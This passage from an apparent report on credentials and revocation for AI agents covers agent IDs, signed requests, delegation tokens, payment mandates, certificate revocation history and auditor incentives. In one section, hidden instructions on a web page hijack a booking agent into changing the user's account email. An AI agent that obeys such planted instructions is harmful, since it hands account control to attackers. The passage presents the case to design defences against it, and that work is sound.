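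An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections, digital signatures and records that tie an ID to particular outputs can help prevent these attacks. Someone relying on the ID would then know who issued it and which agent it belongs to. Chan and colleagues leave open whether the issuer deserves trust and whether the attributes the ID lists are accurate. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, so a genuine ID could have linked to an outdated document.

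### Signed requests

Programs that visit websites usually give a name, but any program can give a false one. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal developed through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, an agent signs its requests. The site checks the signature against a public key that the company running the agent publishes on its own website. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, reports that some agents running in the cloud now sign their traffic.

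A valid signature proves that the request came from someone with the company's private key. Early drafts of Web Bot Auth required the signature to cover the name of the site receiving the request, so it couldn't be reused on another site, but didn't require it to cover what the agent was asking for. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft for authorising agents, also has them sign every request. These signatures are meant to show the service that the agent holds the right key and that nobody has changed the message.

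These proposals are still changing. Flanagan points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) that two teams independently named their proposals AAuth. She also cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that discussion in an IETF working group doesn't make a draft a standard.

A Web Bot Auth signature does not show whether any customer sent the agent. Like a web certificate, it also does not show whether the company behind it is honest.

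### Proof of permission

OAuth, a standard nearly two decades old, lets people give software limited access to their accounts. For example, someone can let a calendar app read their flight bookings without giving it their airline password. But *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth fits agents badly, because it assumes that a person is there to consent and that one app deals directly with one service. Developers who use it unchanged may have the agent reuse the person's token, which makes the agent and the person indistinguishable to the service, or they may give the agent a permanent key with far too much access.

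*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the person and comes from the service they use to sign in. The second describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, records what the person allows the agent to do. The person signs this token, which refers to the other two, so a thief can't simply attach the permission to a different agent. The delegation token should also include conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking whether the person has cancelled it.

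The description of the agent can prevent mistakes as well as fraud. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's diagnostic agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can only read text, but the portal treats it as a doctor, so its diagnosis leaves out a specialist's video assessment. If the credentials had stated this limit, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

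The permission has to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. A language model told to avoid "sensitive data" has to interpret the phrase, and an attacker's hidden instructions could change that interpretation. South and colleagues suggest having a model translate the person's wishes into fixed rules, such as a list of folders the agent may open, and having the person review those rules. Software outside the agent enforces them, so they still apply if someone hijacks the agent.

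A delegation token proves that someone with the person's key approved the rules. The person may not have understood the rules, especially after approving dozens of similar requests without reading them. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future research.

### Payments

Payment companies need this kind of proof when a customer disputes a purchase. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) set up a working group on how agents sign in and began developing specifications for agent payments. The payment work started from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop.

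Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the customer wants to buy, and a payment mandate covers how they want to pay. Both start as "open" mandates containing only conditions, such as a budget. Once the agent has filled a basket, they become "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and amount. The customer can approve the final purchase or let the agent complete it alone, as in Google's example of an agent that buys scarce tickets the moment they go on sale.

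Verifiable Intent links the customer's identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record, according to the FIDO Alliance. The shop and the bank can each see only the parts they need. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has also released a draft framework for agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the customer authorised.

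These records can prove what the customer approved and whether the purchase stayed within those limits, but not whether the agent chose well or was following an attacker's instructions. For example, if the customer set a €200 limit and the agent bought a €190 ticket for a journey that usually costs €40, the record would show no problem.

The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, covers shopping and other dealings with companies, but its permissions started out broad. According to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), customers using the October draft could choose only between read-only and write access. Charles (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, describes an extension for important actions, in which the company proposes a specific action and the customer's approval applies only to that version of it. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reported that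 version 1.0 came out in November, but that signed approvals, and payments tied to an approval, were still on the roadmap.

### Ten fields

Suppose Larkfield, the company with the email agent, also runs an agent that books travel. Ana asks it to buy her train tickets today and spend no more than €200. A credential combining the best of these proposals could have ten fields.

| Field | Ana's credential | Abuse it limits |
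|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The identity service Ana signs in with | A fraudster vouching for themselves |
| Operator | Larkfield | A company denying that it ran the agent |
| Agent and version | Booking agent 4.2, with an ID for this session | An untested version using an older one's results |
| Person represented | A code that only this railway can match to Ana's account | An agent using a stranger's account |
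| Permitted actions | Search for tickets and buy them for Ana | A hijacked agent changing her account |
| Spending limit | €200 in total | One huge purchase, or many small ones |
| Intended recipient | This railway's website | A dishonest site reusing the credential elsewhere |
| Expiry | Midnight tonight | Someone using a permission Ana has forgotten |
| Link to evidence | A signed report of tests on version 4.2 | A vague claim that the agent is "tested" |
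| Where to check status | An address that reports cancellations | Someone using the credential after Ana cancels it |

Different parties should vouch for different fields. Ana decides what to permit, Larkfield knows which version it is running, and an outside tester can sign the test report. If the identity service signed all ten fields, the railway might assume the service had checked the tests when it had only checked who Ana was. The agent also needs its own private key to sign each request, or anyone who copied the credential could use it until midnight.

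The spending limit is hard to enforce if the credential doesn't name a recipient. The agent could spend €200 at each of five railways, and each railway would see a purchase within the limit. Naming one railway prevents this, but Ana may want the agent to compare several. In that case, her bank could enforce the limit by issuing a temporary card number that stops working after €200 of spending.

The agent might also give another agent part of the job and €80 of the budget. The railway would need to see both Ana's original permission and the smaller one the first agent passed on, to check that the second agent had no more authority than the first. *AI Identity* reports that no widely deployed token format can record and prove such a chain of permissions. Until one can, it would be sensible to let agents pass on permission to spend money only if the person has explicitly allowed it.

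### A valid ID and a hijacked agent

While looking up train times, Ana's agent opens a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions to change the email address on her railway account to the attacker's. If the agent followed them, the attacker could reset her password and take over the account, including any saved card.

Loosemore recommends three checks on every consequential request. For this one, they would go as follows.

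1. Operator: the railway checks the signature and confirms that Larkfield runs the agent. The signature is genuine, so the request passes.
2. Permission: the railway compares the request with the permitted actions. Ana allowed the agent to buy tickets, not to change her email address, so the railway refuses.
3. The service's own limits: suppose Ana had carelessly given the agent full write access, so that the request passed the second check. The railway could still require her to confirm any new email address herself, and she would say no.

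The hijacking doesn't change who runs the agent, which version it is or which key it holds. A railway that let agents from reputable companies skip the other checks would therefore give the attacker the benefit of Larkfield's reputation. In the earn-then-exploit experiments, checking identifiers against a registry let some attacks through, while checking each sensitive action stopped every attack.

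The three checks can't stop every harmful request. If the attacker told the agent to buy a €190 ticket for a friend, the railway would notice only if it compared the passenger's name with Ana's permission. If the attacker told it to buy a useless ticket in Ana's own name, just to waste her money, the request would pass all three checks, though she couldn't lose more than €200. Loosemore also recommends a receipt and a way to undo the action, which might let Ana get her money back.

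The receipt and any request for confirmation have to reach Ana by a route the agent doesn't control. If the agent can read her email, it could click the link in a confirmation message itself. *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) describes one possible remedy, in which a provider confirms, in a form that software can read, that a human was present and approved a particular action. The railway should reserve such checks for changes like a new email address, since Ana would soon stop reading them if she got one for every ticket.

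### What the padlock taught browser makers

Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, wrote for the World Economic Forum that the browser padlock gave people a reason to trust an unfamiliar shop with their card number. Encryption made online shopping safer, but the padlock and a more elaborate sign beside it proved to be poor guides to whom to trust.

The more elaborate sign was a company's name next to the web address, often in green. Browsers displayed it for sites with an extended-validation certificate, for which a certificate authority checked the company's legal identity. In 2019 Google researchers published a very large experiment in which Chrome removed the sign for some users. Most measures of their behavior didn't change. The researchers also tested 14 ways of displaying company names and web addresses, and none significantly improved people's understanding of a login page's identity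 or security. Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar that autumn.

The name could mislead even people who noticed it. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc., unrelated to the well-known payments company Stripe, and obtained an extended-validation certificate for his company.

The browser padlock meant only that the connection was encrypted. Google said in 2023 that just 11% of participants in an earlier study had correctly understood its meaning. Chrome replaced the padlock that September with a neutral icon that opens the site's settings. By then most sites used encryption, so it was more useful to warn people when a connection wasn't encrypted.

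A general "trusted agent" badge would repeat the mistake made with the padlock. Ana might think it meant the agent would find a good price, while the railway might take it as permission for the agent to change her account. A more useful label would be "Booking agent 4.2, run by Larkfield. Hidden instructions took control in 12 of 100 tests on 3 November 2026." From this, the railway can see that it still needs to check each action, and anyone can see if the tests are old or cover a different version.

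Clearer wording may not be enough, given how little Google's 14 variations achieved. Software should compare the fields and show Ana a message only when she has something to decide. The message could read, "Your booking agent is trying to change your account's email address. You have only allowed it to buy tickets." She could decide without knowing anything about Larkfield's test results.

### Tracking

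An ID that an agent shows at every website could track its user much as a cookie does. Chan and colleagues warn that a long-running agent's activity could reveal a lot about its user's preferences, and that advertisers or political groups might try to influence the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

The "person represented" field solves part of this by using a different code for Ana at each company. Charles's software for the Personal Agent Protocol does the same. South and colleagues also recommend credentials that let someone prove one fact without revealing the rest. For example, Ana could show that she is old enough for a senior fare without giving her date of birth.

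However, separate codes make it harder to stop a misbehaving agent. If the railway discovered that someone had hijacked Ana's agent, it couldn't identify the agent to a hotel, which would know it by a different code. Larkfield could keep a private list linking the codes and shut the agent down everywhere after a complaint. This would still protect Ana from tracking by shops, but a hacker could steal the list and a government could demand it. She would also have to trust Larkfield, though it probably already knows most of what its agent does for her.

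### Small developers and powerful issuers

Someone who runs an agent on their own computer may have no recognised company to vouch for it. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service like Let's Encrypt. It could confirm that a developer controls a key or a domain, but it couldn't test the agent, so the credential's evidence field would be blank.

Services could give such agents lower limits instead of shutting them out. Suppose attackers can hijack an untested agent 30% of the time, but it can spend only €20. They would gain at most €6 per attempt on average. If they could hijack a tested agent only 2% of the time, but it could spend €1,000, they would gain up to €20 per attempt on average. The Personal Agent Protocol's website shows a similar approach for a hotel. Any agent can search for rooms, but it can see a customer's reservations only after the customer signs in, and it can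 book only with the customer's approval.

A few large companies may still set the rules. FIDO's group on agent sign-in began with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, while Mastercard and Visa chaired the payments group. Meta's agent Muse first looks for a Personal Agent Protocol file on every site it visits, according to PyTorchKR. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports Meta's figure of 10 million US downloads of the Muse app in 40 days. A shop that wants those customers has a strong reason to support the protocol, even if it dislikes the terms.

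Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, argues that whoever chooses the default permissions will have a great deal of power, because most customers will accept them. An open standard doesn't solve this by itself, because even if anyone can issue compatible credentials, a railway, for example, doesn't have to accept them.

If Ana could sign her own permission and choose who confirms her identity, any one company would have less control. The EU's digital identity wallets could give her another option. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that FIDO and the WE BUILD project see the wallets as a foundation for agents. But a government could also abuse its control over identity, so people would need a choice of issuers. Regulators could require large services to accept several issuers.

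### Agents that show no credential

Many agents may never show a credential. If an agent works in Ana's browser, where she is signed in to the railway's website, the railway may receive the same cookies and device information as it would from Ana herself. Loosemore notes that a service can sometimes guess from an agent's behaviour that software is in control, but can't reliably tell whether the customer authorised it.

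A credential scheme can even make this worse. If an agent with a credential can spend only €200, while one without can do anything Ana can, developers have a good reason to leave the credential out. The railway therefore needs to apply its own limits to every session. It should ask for confirmation of a new email address whether the request seems to come from Ana or an agent, which would also help if a thief had her password. Loosemore recommends treating a signed-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a human is using it.

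Agents also need a reason to identify themselves. The railway could offer agents with credentials a faster connection, or let them buy tickets within Ana's limits without asking her again. A signed permission would also help settle a dispute over whether she had authorised a purchase. If the agent used her browser without a credential, the railway might have only a record that her account bought a ticket, which wouldn't show whether she or the agent had bought it.

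## How can a credential be withdrawn in time?

Ana can cancel her booking agent's permission at any time, but the railway will keep selling tickets to the agent until it learns that she has. Revocation therefore requires the issuer to withdraw the credential before it expires and relying parties to find out that it has been withdrawn. The issuer can withdraw it in seconds, but reaching everyone who might accept it is much harder. The web has the longest record of attempts to do this, because anyone who steals a website's private key can impersonate the site for as long as browsers accept its certificate.

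### Lists and live queries

The oldest method is a published list. When a website reports a stolen key, the certificate authority adds the serial number of the website's certificate to a list of revoked certificates, then signs and publishes the list. Browsers download the list and reject any certificate on it. If a browser can't reach the authority, its last copy still protects against certificates revoked before the download, as Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* points out. The authority learns that somebody downloaded the list, but not which sites they visit.

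These lists are too big for browsers to download in full every day. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, there are about 3,000 of them, totalling 300 MB. Chrome instead downloads a hand-picked list of about 1% of all revocations. Since version 137, Firefox on desktop computers has used a compressed format that covers every revocation in public certificate logs. It requires downloading about 300 kB a day and updates every 12 hours. Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably pick out the revocations that matter, since about half of them come without a stated reason.

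A browser can also check one certificate at a time through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). It sends the certificate's serial number to the authority, which returns a signed answer. If the browser rejected the certificate whenever no answer came, a breakdown at one authority could cut people off from a large part of the web. People would also have trouble signing in to hotel Wi-Fi, which often blocks everything except its own login page.

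Browsers therefore generally accepted the certificate. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Chrome, described making every status check fail and then visiting secure websites. Internet Explorer and Safari showed no sign of a problem. Firefox at most dropped the company name beside the address, and Chrome showed a small warning on Windows and Mac. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared the status check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check tends to fail when it is needed because an attacker who can intercept someone's connection to a website can usually block the check too.

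Live queries also reveal to the authority which website each internet address is visiting. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave this as the main reason Let's Encrypt switched off its service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month. Let's Encrypt didn't keep the information, but Aas noted that an authority could do so by accident or under a legal order. Let's Encrypt now publishes only lists of withdrawn certificates. According to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025), Google's certificate authority also planned to stop answering live queries, but postponed this until 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time.

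A website can protect its visitors' privacy by fetching the signed answer itself and passing it on to them, which is called stapling. The authority then receives requests only from the website. But someone with a stolen certificate can leave the answer out, and a browser that tolerates missing answers will still accept the certificate.

### Status lists for digital credentials

W3C has standardised a much smaller kind of list for newer digital credentials. The issuer gives each credential a position on the list, say number 40,512, and publishes the list as a long string of ones and zeros, where a one means the credential has been withdrawn. The railway downloads the whole string and checks position 40,512.

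A list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kB before compression. The issuer can see that the railway downloaded the list, but not which credential it wanted to check. Privacy is best protected if the railway downloads the list on a schedule. If it does so only when Ana's agent turns up, an issuer that knows when she uses the agent could make a good guess that the railway is checking her credential. The railway can also keep her position number and look up later whether she has cancelled, which Ana might not like.

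Revocation has no effect if the railway never checks the list. If the railway is offline, it can use its last copy, but it needs a rule for when that copy is too old. A sensible rule would depend on the request. A day-old copy is good enough for an agent searching for trains, but a change to Ana's email address should wait for a fresh one.

### Credentials that lapse

An issuer can avoid relying on status checks by issuing short-lived credentials. Ana's agent might get one that lasts 15 minutes and request another before it expires. To withdraw the agent's authority, the issuer stops renewing the credential. A railway that is offline or never checks for revocations will still reject the expired credential, as long as it reads the expiry time and its clock is right. Langley recommended this for websites in 2011, with certificates lasting a few days.

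The web is slowly moving toward shorter certificate lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, five abstentions and no votes against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. The Forum argued that a certificate records what was true when the authority issued it and becomes less reliable with time. Status services need several parties to act, whereas browsers already enforce expiry dates very reliably.

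The limit on certificate lifetimes fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029, according to the schedule published by the security researcher Scott Helme. Let's Encrypt is moving faster and will cut its default from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). It has said it will reach 45 days by February 2028. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced an optional certificate that lasts 160 hours, but Let's Encrypt doesn't plan to make it the default because many websites haven't fully automated their renewals.

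A thief can do a lot of damage in 47 days, so browsers will still need revocation lists. In *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, Ristić (2026) reports that Apple intends to set a seven-day limit for a new kind of certificate designed to resist quantum computers, and that Chrome's draft policy suggests a similar limit. Ristić supports short lifetimes but warns that they leave little time for repairs. A website that renews a 47-day certificate after 30 days has about two weeks to fix a failed renewal, but only three days if it renews a seven-day certificate after four.

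Ana's agent would have far less time to spare. If it renewed its 15-minute credential after ten minutes, a fault at the issuer lasting more than five minutes would stop it from working. To limit the disruption, the railway could let agents whose credentials have just expired search for trains but not buy tickets. The issuer should be able to handle the renewal requests. A million agents renewing every ten minutes would send about 1,700 requests a second, while Let's Encrypt's status service handled more than 140,000 a second at its peak.

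The issuer would also learn when each agent was active. If every credential named its intended recipient, the issuer would learn which companies Ana dealt with too, much as certificate authorities did with live queries.

### How many actions get through

Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent that takes 200 actions an hour. Its operator needs six hours to detect the attack and another two to decide to withdraw the credential. Relying parties that have already checked the credential keep a cached copy and accept it for up to 24 more hours. The number of actions after the compromise could therefore reach

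200 × (6 + 2 + 24) = 6,400

With a 15-minute credential and no other caching, the last delay falls from 24 hours to 15 minutes. The total falls to 1,650 actions, of which detection accounts for 1,200. The table shows the effect of further changes.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Credential still accepted | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour cache | 6 hours | 2 hours | 24 hours | 6,400 |
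| 15-minute credential | 6 hours | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 1,650 |
| 1-minute credential | 6 hours | 2 hours | 1 minute | 1,603 |
| 15-minute credential, automatic suspension | 6 hours | None | 15 minutes | 1,250 |
| 15-minute credential, faster detection | 1 hour | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 650 |
| 15-minute credential, both improvements | 1 hour | None | 15 minutes | 250 |

Shortening the credential's lifetime from 15 minutes to one minute would prevent only 47 more actions, while making the issuer handle 15 times as many renewals. The operator would do better to spend the money on monitoring. It could also limit the agent's speed. At 20 actions an hour, even the six-hour detection time would allow only 165 actions with a 15-minute credential.

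These totals assume that the attacker controls the agent, which keeps renewing its credential until somebody steps in. A thief who had copied the credential and its key, but had no way to renew it, could take at most 50 actions even if nobody noticed the theft, though that can still be too many. The short-lived token stolen from TanStack lasted long enough for the attacker to publish 84 malicious files.

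### Photos signed before the theft

A photo's credential may have to remain checkable for years, so it can't just lapse like an agent's. C2PA's solution is a trusted timestamp. When a camera or program signs a picture, it can get a signed record of the time from an independent service. If the certificate later expires or someone steals the key, a validator can use that record to confirm that the signature was made earlier. C2PA says an issuer can therefore limit a revocation to some of a signer's work, according to its date.

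To withdraw a credential in time, the issuer has to know when the problem began. Suppose a news agency signs 300 photos a day and discovers on 20 March that its key has been stolen. Its records show that the theft could have happened at any time since 1 March. If the issuer makes the revocation effective from 20 March, any forgeries the thief has already signed and timestamped will stay valid. If it chooses 1 March, 5,700 genuine photos will lose their credentials. The earlier date is safer, and the agency can sign those photos again with a new key if it has kept the originals, but copies that newspapers have already published will still fail the check.

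A cutoff date can't separate good signatures from bad ones if the fault was there from the start, as it was when Nikon revoked all its camera certificates.

Timestamps also have weaknesses. The security analysis summarised in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which covers C2PA's specifications up to April 2026, found that someone can replace a picture's timestamp without a validator detecting it, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An honest timestamping service records only the present time, so it would be easier for an attacker to make an old signature look new than the reverse. After a theft, an attacker could still do harm this way by moving a genuine photo's timestamp past the cut-off date.

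C2PA says its credentials can stay checkable indefinitely, even after a certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. But this depends on a trusted timestamp, which is optional, and some credentials have failed much sooner. One picture from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a credential check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. By comparison, US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

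The analysis also criticises how C2PA handles revocation. C2PA's specifications make the check optional, and validators that do check must use live queries, not revocation lists. C2PA chose live queries to protect privacy, which is odd because Let's Encrypt gave them up for the same reason. The researchers say lists would protect privacy better, and Firefox's experience supports this.

As an alternative, C2PA lets the program that signs a picture fetch the certificate's status when it signs and store it in the credential. Anyone can then read the status offline, and the issuer doesn't learn who is looking at the picture. But a status recorded at signing can't show a theft discovered later.

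### Removing an issuer

If an attacker breaks into the issuer, revoking individual credentials may not be enough. Relying parties may have to stop trusting the issuer, which can invalidate every credential it has granted. Dropping an issuer is easiest when few people depend on it.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to create more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them, for Google, to spy on about 300,000 internet users, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't tell the public about the break-in. Within days of the Google certificate coming to light in late August, browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. Blocking only the known false certificates wasn't enough because investigators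 couldn't rule out others.

The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates for its own websites. Browser makers at first kept trusting the government's certificates, then stopped trusting those too. The government asked Microsoft to delay its update in the Netherlands, and Microsoft held it back for about a week so that officials could replace the certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

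Entrust, a much larger authority with many banks and government bodies among its customers, was phased out more slowly. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates because of years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, rather than a break-in. Earlier that year, Entrust had put off revoking more than 26,000 certificates that didn't follow the rules. Chrome's cut-off eventually fell in November 2024. Certificates issued before then kept working until they expired, so customers had up to 13 months to move. Chrome took each certificate's date from independent public logs, so Entrust couldn't avoid the cut-off by backdating certificates.

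The gradual approach suited Entrust because its existing certificates still named the right websites. It would have been dangerous with DigiNotar, because the false certificates already existed and would have kept working. If a large issuer suffered a break-in like DigiNotar's, relying parties would have to choose between accepting forgeries and cutting off many honest holders. Companies can make that choice easier by arranging a second issuer in advance. Short lifetimes also help, since a gradual exit like Entrust's would take less than seven weeks with 47-day certificates.

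C2PA's technical specification (2026) now also supports gradual withdrawal by allowing an issuer's entry on the trust list to have an end date. Validators reject signatures timestamped after that date but still accept earlier ones. A picture without a trusted timestamp fails validation as soon as the date passes, because the validator has to use the current time instead.

### Suspension, notice and appeal

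An operator that suspects an attack needs to act before it can prove one. It can suspend the credential, which temporarily stops relying parties from accepting it, and revoke it permanently only after an investigation. W3C's status lists support both. Suspension can avoid the two-hour decision in the earlier example if the monitoring software can suspend an agent's credential by itself.

Automatic suspension will also stop a lot of legitimate work. If only 5 of every 100 alarms are real, it will interrupt 19 agents that are working properly for each one that isn't. That is acceptable when an agent can move large sums of money, but not when it can only look up train times.

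Narrowing the credential's scope does less damage. When Ana's agent next renews its credential, the issuer could give it one that allows searching but not buying. Ana could still plan her journey while Larkfield investigates, and if the railway enforces the new limits, a hijacker couldn't spend her money.

A credential system needs rules on who may order a suspension. *Digital Credential Revocation and Suspension*, part of Italy's technical rules for digital identity wallets, lists several parties that can trigger a change of status, including the wallet provider and the body that holds the underlying record. Legal authorities can also do so in cases of proven illegal activity, and users can do so by deleting the credential. For an agent, Ana should be able to withdraw her permission at any time without giving a reason. A stranger's complaint should require some evidence, or a rival company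 could shut down Larkfield's agents with false reports.

Larkfield should hear about a suspension only when it takes effect, because advance warning would give a dishonest operator time to do more harm. The railway needs more detail than the single bit on a status list that marks a credential as suspended. If the notice gives the probable start of the compromise, the railway can find the tickets the agent has bought since then and contact the customers affected. The railway also needs to know whether the problem concerns one session, every copy of version 4.2 or Larkfield as a whole.

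Quick revocation can be very hard on holders who have done nothing wrong. In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had left out a small step when checking who controlled some domains. Industry rules required it to revoke more than 83,000 certificates, belonging to about 6,800 customers, within 24 hours. One customer, the health-benefits company Alegeus, obtained a temporary court order to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates. DigiCert then gave customers in exceptional circumstances up to five days from its first notice.

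The missing step was DigiCert's mistake, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it, so a few more days probably did little harm. But if customers can always get a delay by citing disruption, the 24-hour rule won't mean much, and Entrust's reluctance to enforce such rules is one reason browser makers lost trust in it. An issuer should decide in advance which problems require immediate action and which can wait.

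A holder who appeals a suspension should see the evidence, and the reviewer should be someone who didn't order the suspension. If the possible harm is serious, the credential should stay suspended during the appeal. The reviewer then needs a short deadline, because a small developer could lose most of its customers during a month-long appeal, even if it wins. Relying parties should hear when an appeal succeeds, since some may have added the developer to their own blocklists.

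### Permission passed to other agents

Suppose Ana's agent has given a second agent €80 of its budget to book part of the journey, and that agent has delegated some of the work to a third. If Ana cancels, all three need to lose their authority. The railway could check every delegation in the chain and refuse the request if anyone has withdrawn one. But it would need to see the whole chain, and today's common credential formats can't prove the whole chain.

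Short lifetimes can have the same effect if no agent issues a credential that outlasts its own. Suppose each credential lasts 15 minutes, and each agent gives the next agent a fresh one just before its own runs out. Without the rule, after the issuer stops renewing the first agent's credential, the second agent could keep working for up to 30 minutes and the third for 45. The rule makes all three stop within 15 minutes.

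Revocation can't undo what the agents have already done. If a hijacked agent used Ana's permission to add a second email address to her railway account, the attacker could still get in through that address after her credential had expired. The railway would have to review everything the agents did and reverse each harmful change.

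## How can an outsider check that a credential still means something?

Quick revocation helps only once somebody discovers that a holder doesn't deserve its credential. The issuer has a reason not to look too hard, because every discovery suggests that its original check was poor. Customers and regulators therefore need a way to judge a credential without relying on what its issuer says.

### Failure rates with and without the badge

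The most useful measure is how often badge holders fail a later check, compared with similar non-holders. Suppose a tester finds that 20 of 1,000 badged email tools send data where they shouldn't, compared with 80 of 1,000 similar unbadged tools. Choosing a badged tool cuts the risk from 8% to 2%. If both groups failed 2% of the time, a buyer would learn nothing from the badge, even though 98% of its holders had passed. Edelman's study of TRUSTe made this kind of comparison and found that sites with the seal did worse than those without it.

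Badged tools may come mostly from large companies, whose tools would have been safer anyway, or they may have more functions and so more ways to fail. A fair comparison would therefore match badged and unbadged tools on things a buyer can already see, such as the job they do, the access they need and roughly how many users they have. Any remaining difference in safety is the information the badge adds to the rest of the listing.

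Issuers usually publish other figures. The number of certificates issued mainly reflects demand, and a directory that approved everybody would issue the most. The pass rate, like TRUSTe's refusal rate, depends on who applies.

Even a pass rate from later tests is hard to interpret without a comparison group. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) manages Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024), laboratories re-tested 1,218 models in 2023 and the agency disqualified 74, for a compliance rate of 94%. But the label would mean very little if 90% of unlabelled products also met the requirements, and a lot if only 30% did. Few issuers of AI badges publish anything as informative as EPA's compliance rate.

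The average also hides poor results for lighting. Lamps, light fittings and decorative lights made up only 132 of the models tested, but 45 of the 74 disqualified. EPA disqualified 29 of the other 1,086 models, or less than 3%. These figures don't give exact failure rates, because some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year, but someone buying a light bulb clearly shouldn't rely on the 94%.

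### The Gujarat experiment

A later check is no use if the person doing it has a reason to lie. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010, that tested a different arrangement on 473 factories.

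The old system had many formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three consecutive years. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably reported some measurements they hadn't taken.

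The researchers randomly chose 233 factories for the new arrangement and left the rest as they were. For the chosen factories, they made three changes:

- They assigned auditors at random, so a factory couldn't pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year. In the second year they paid between 35,000 and 52,500, depending on how accurate the auditor's readings had been.
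- They had outside experts repeat the measurements after a random 20% of visits, usually within about a week. Auditors knew this might happen, but not where.

Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for soot and dust were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Independent teams found only 19% of readings in that range, and most of their readings were higher. Under the new system, auditors put 39% of their readings in that range, compared with 14% in the independent checks. They still favored the factories, but much less than before. Across all the pollutants, auditors became 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study.

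About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions from both groups and found that factories under the new system emitted 28% less, mostly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up. The reforms cost roughly $580 extra per factory per year, including $180 for the repeat checks.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Part of the improvement may have come from paying auditors enough to do the work. About three in ten factories in each group also failed to submit a report, generally without punishment, which honest auditors can do little to prevent.

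A second part of the study doubled the number of government inspections at a random half of a larger group of factories. The regulator sent those factories more warnings but didn't impose significantly more of its costly penalties, such as cutting off their electricity. In the preliminary results, the factories' pollution didn't fall significantly. More checking may achieve little if those who fail aren't penalized.

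In 2015 the regulator began using software to assign auditors to factories at random across the state, so that neither its officials nor the factories could influence the choice. Factories now pay a fixed price for their audits.

### Would it work for AI?

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors who can all do the job. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers could use. But very few organisations can judge whether a leading AI model could help someone attack a power grid, and some of them already work for the companies they would be judging. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors form consortia or subcontract to cover all the necessary skills. It also proposes standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.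 But qualifications and a limit on repeat audits didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so the paper's call to explore other ways of paying auditors may matter more.

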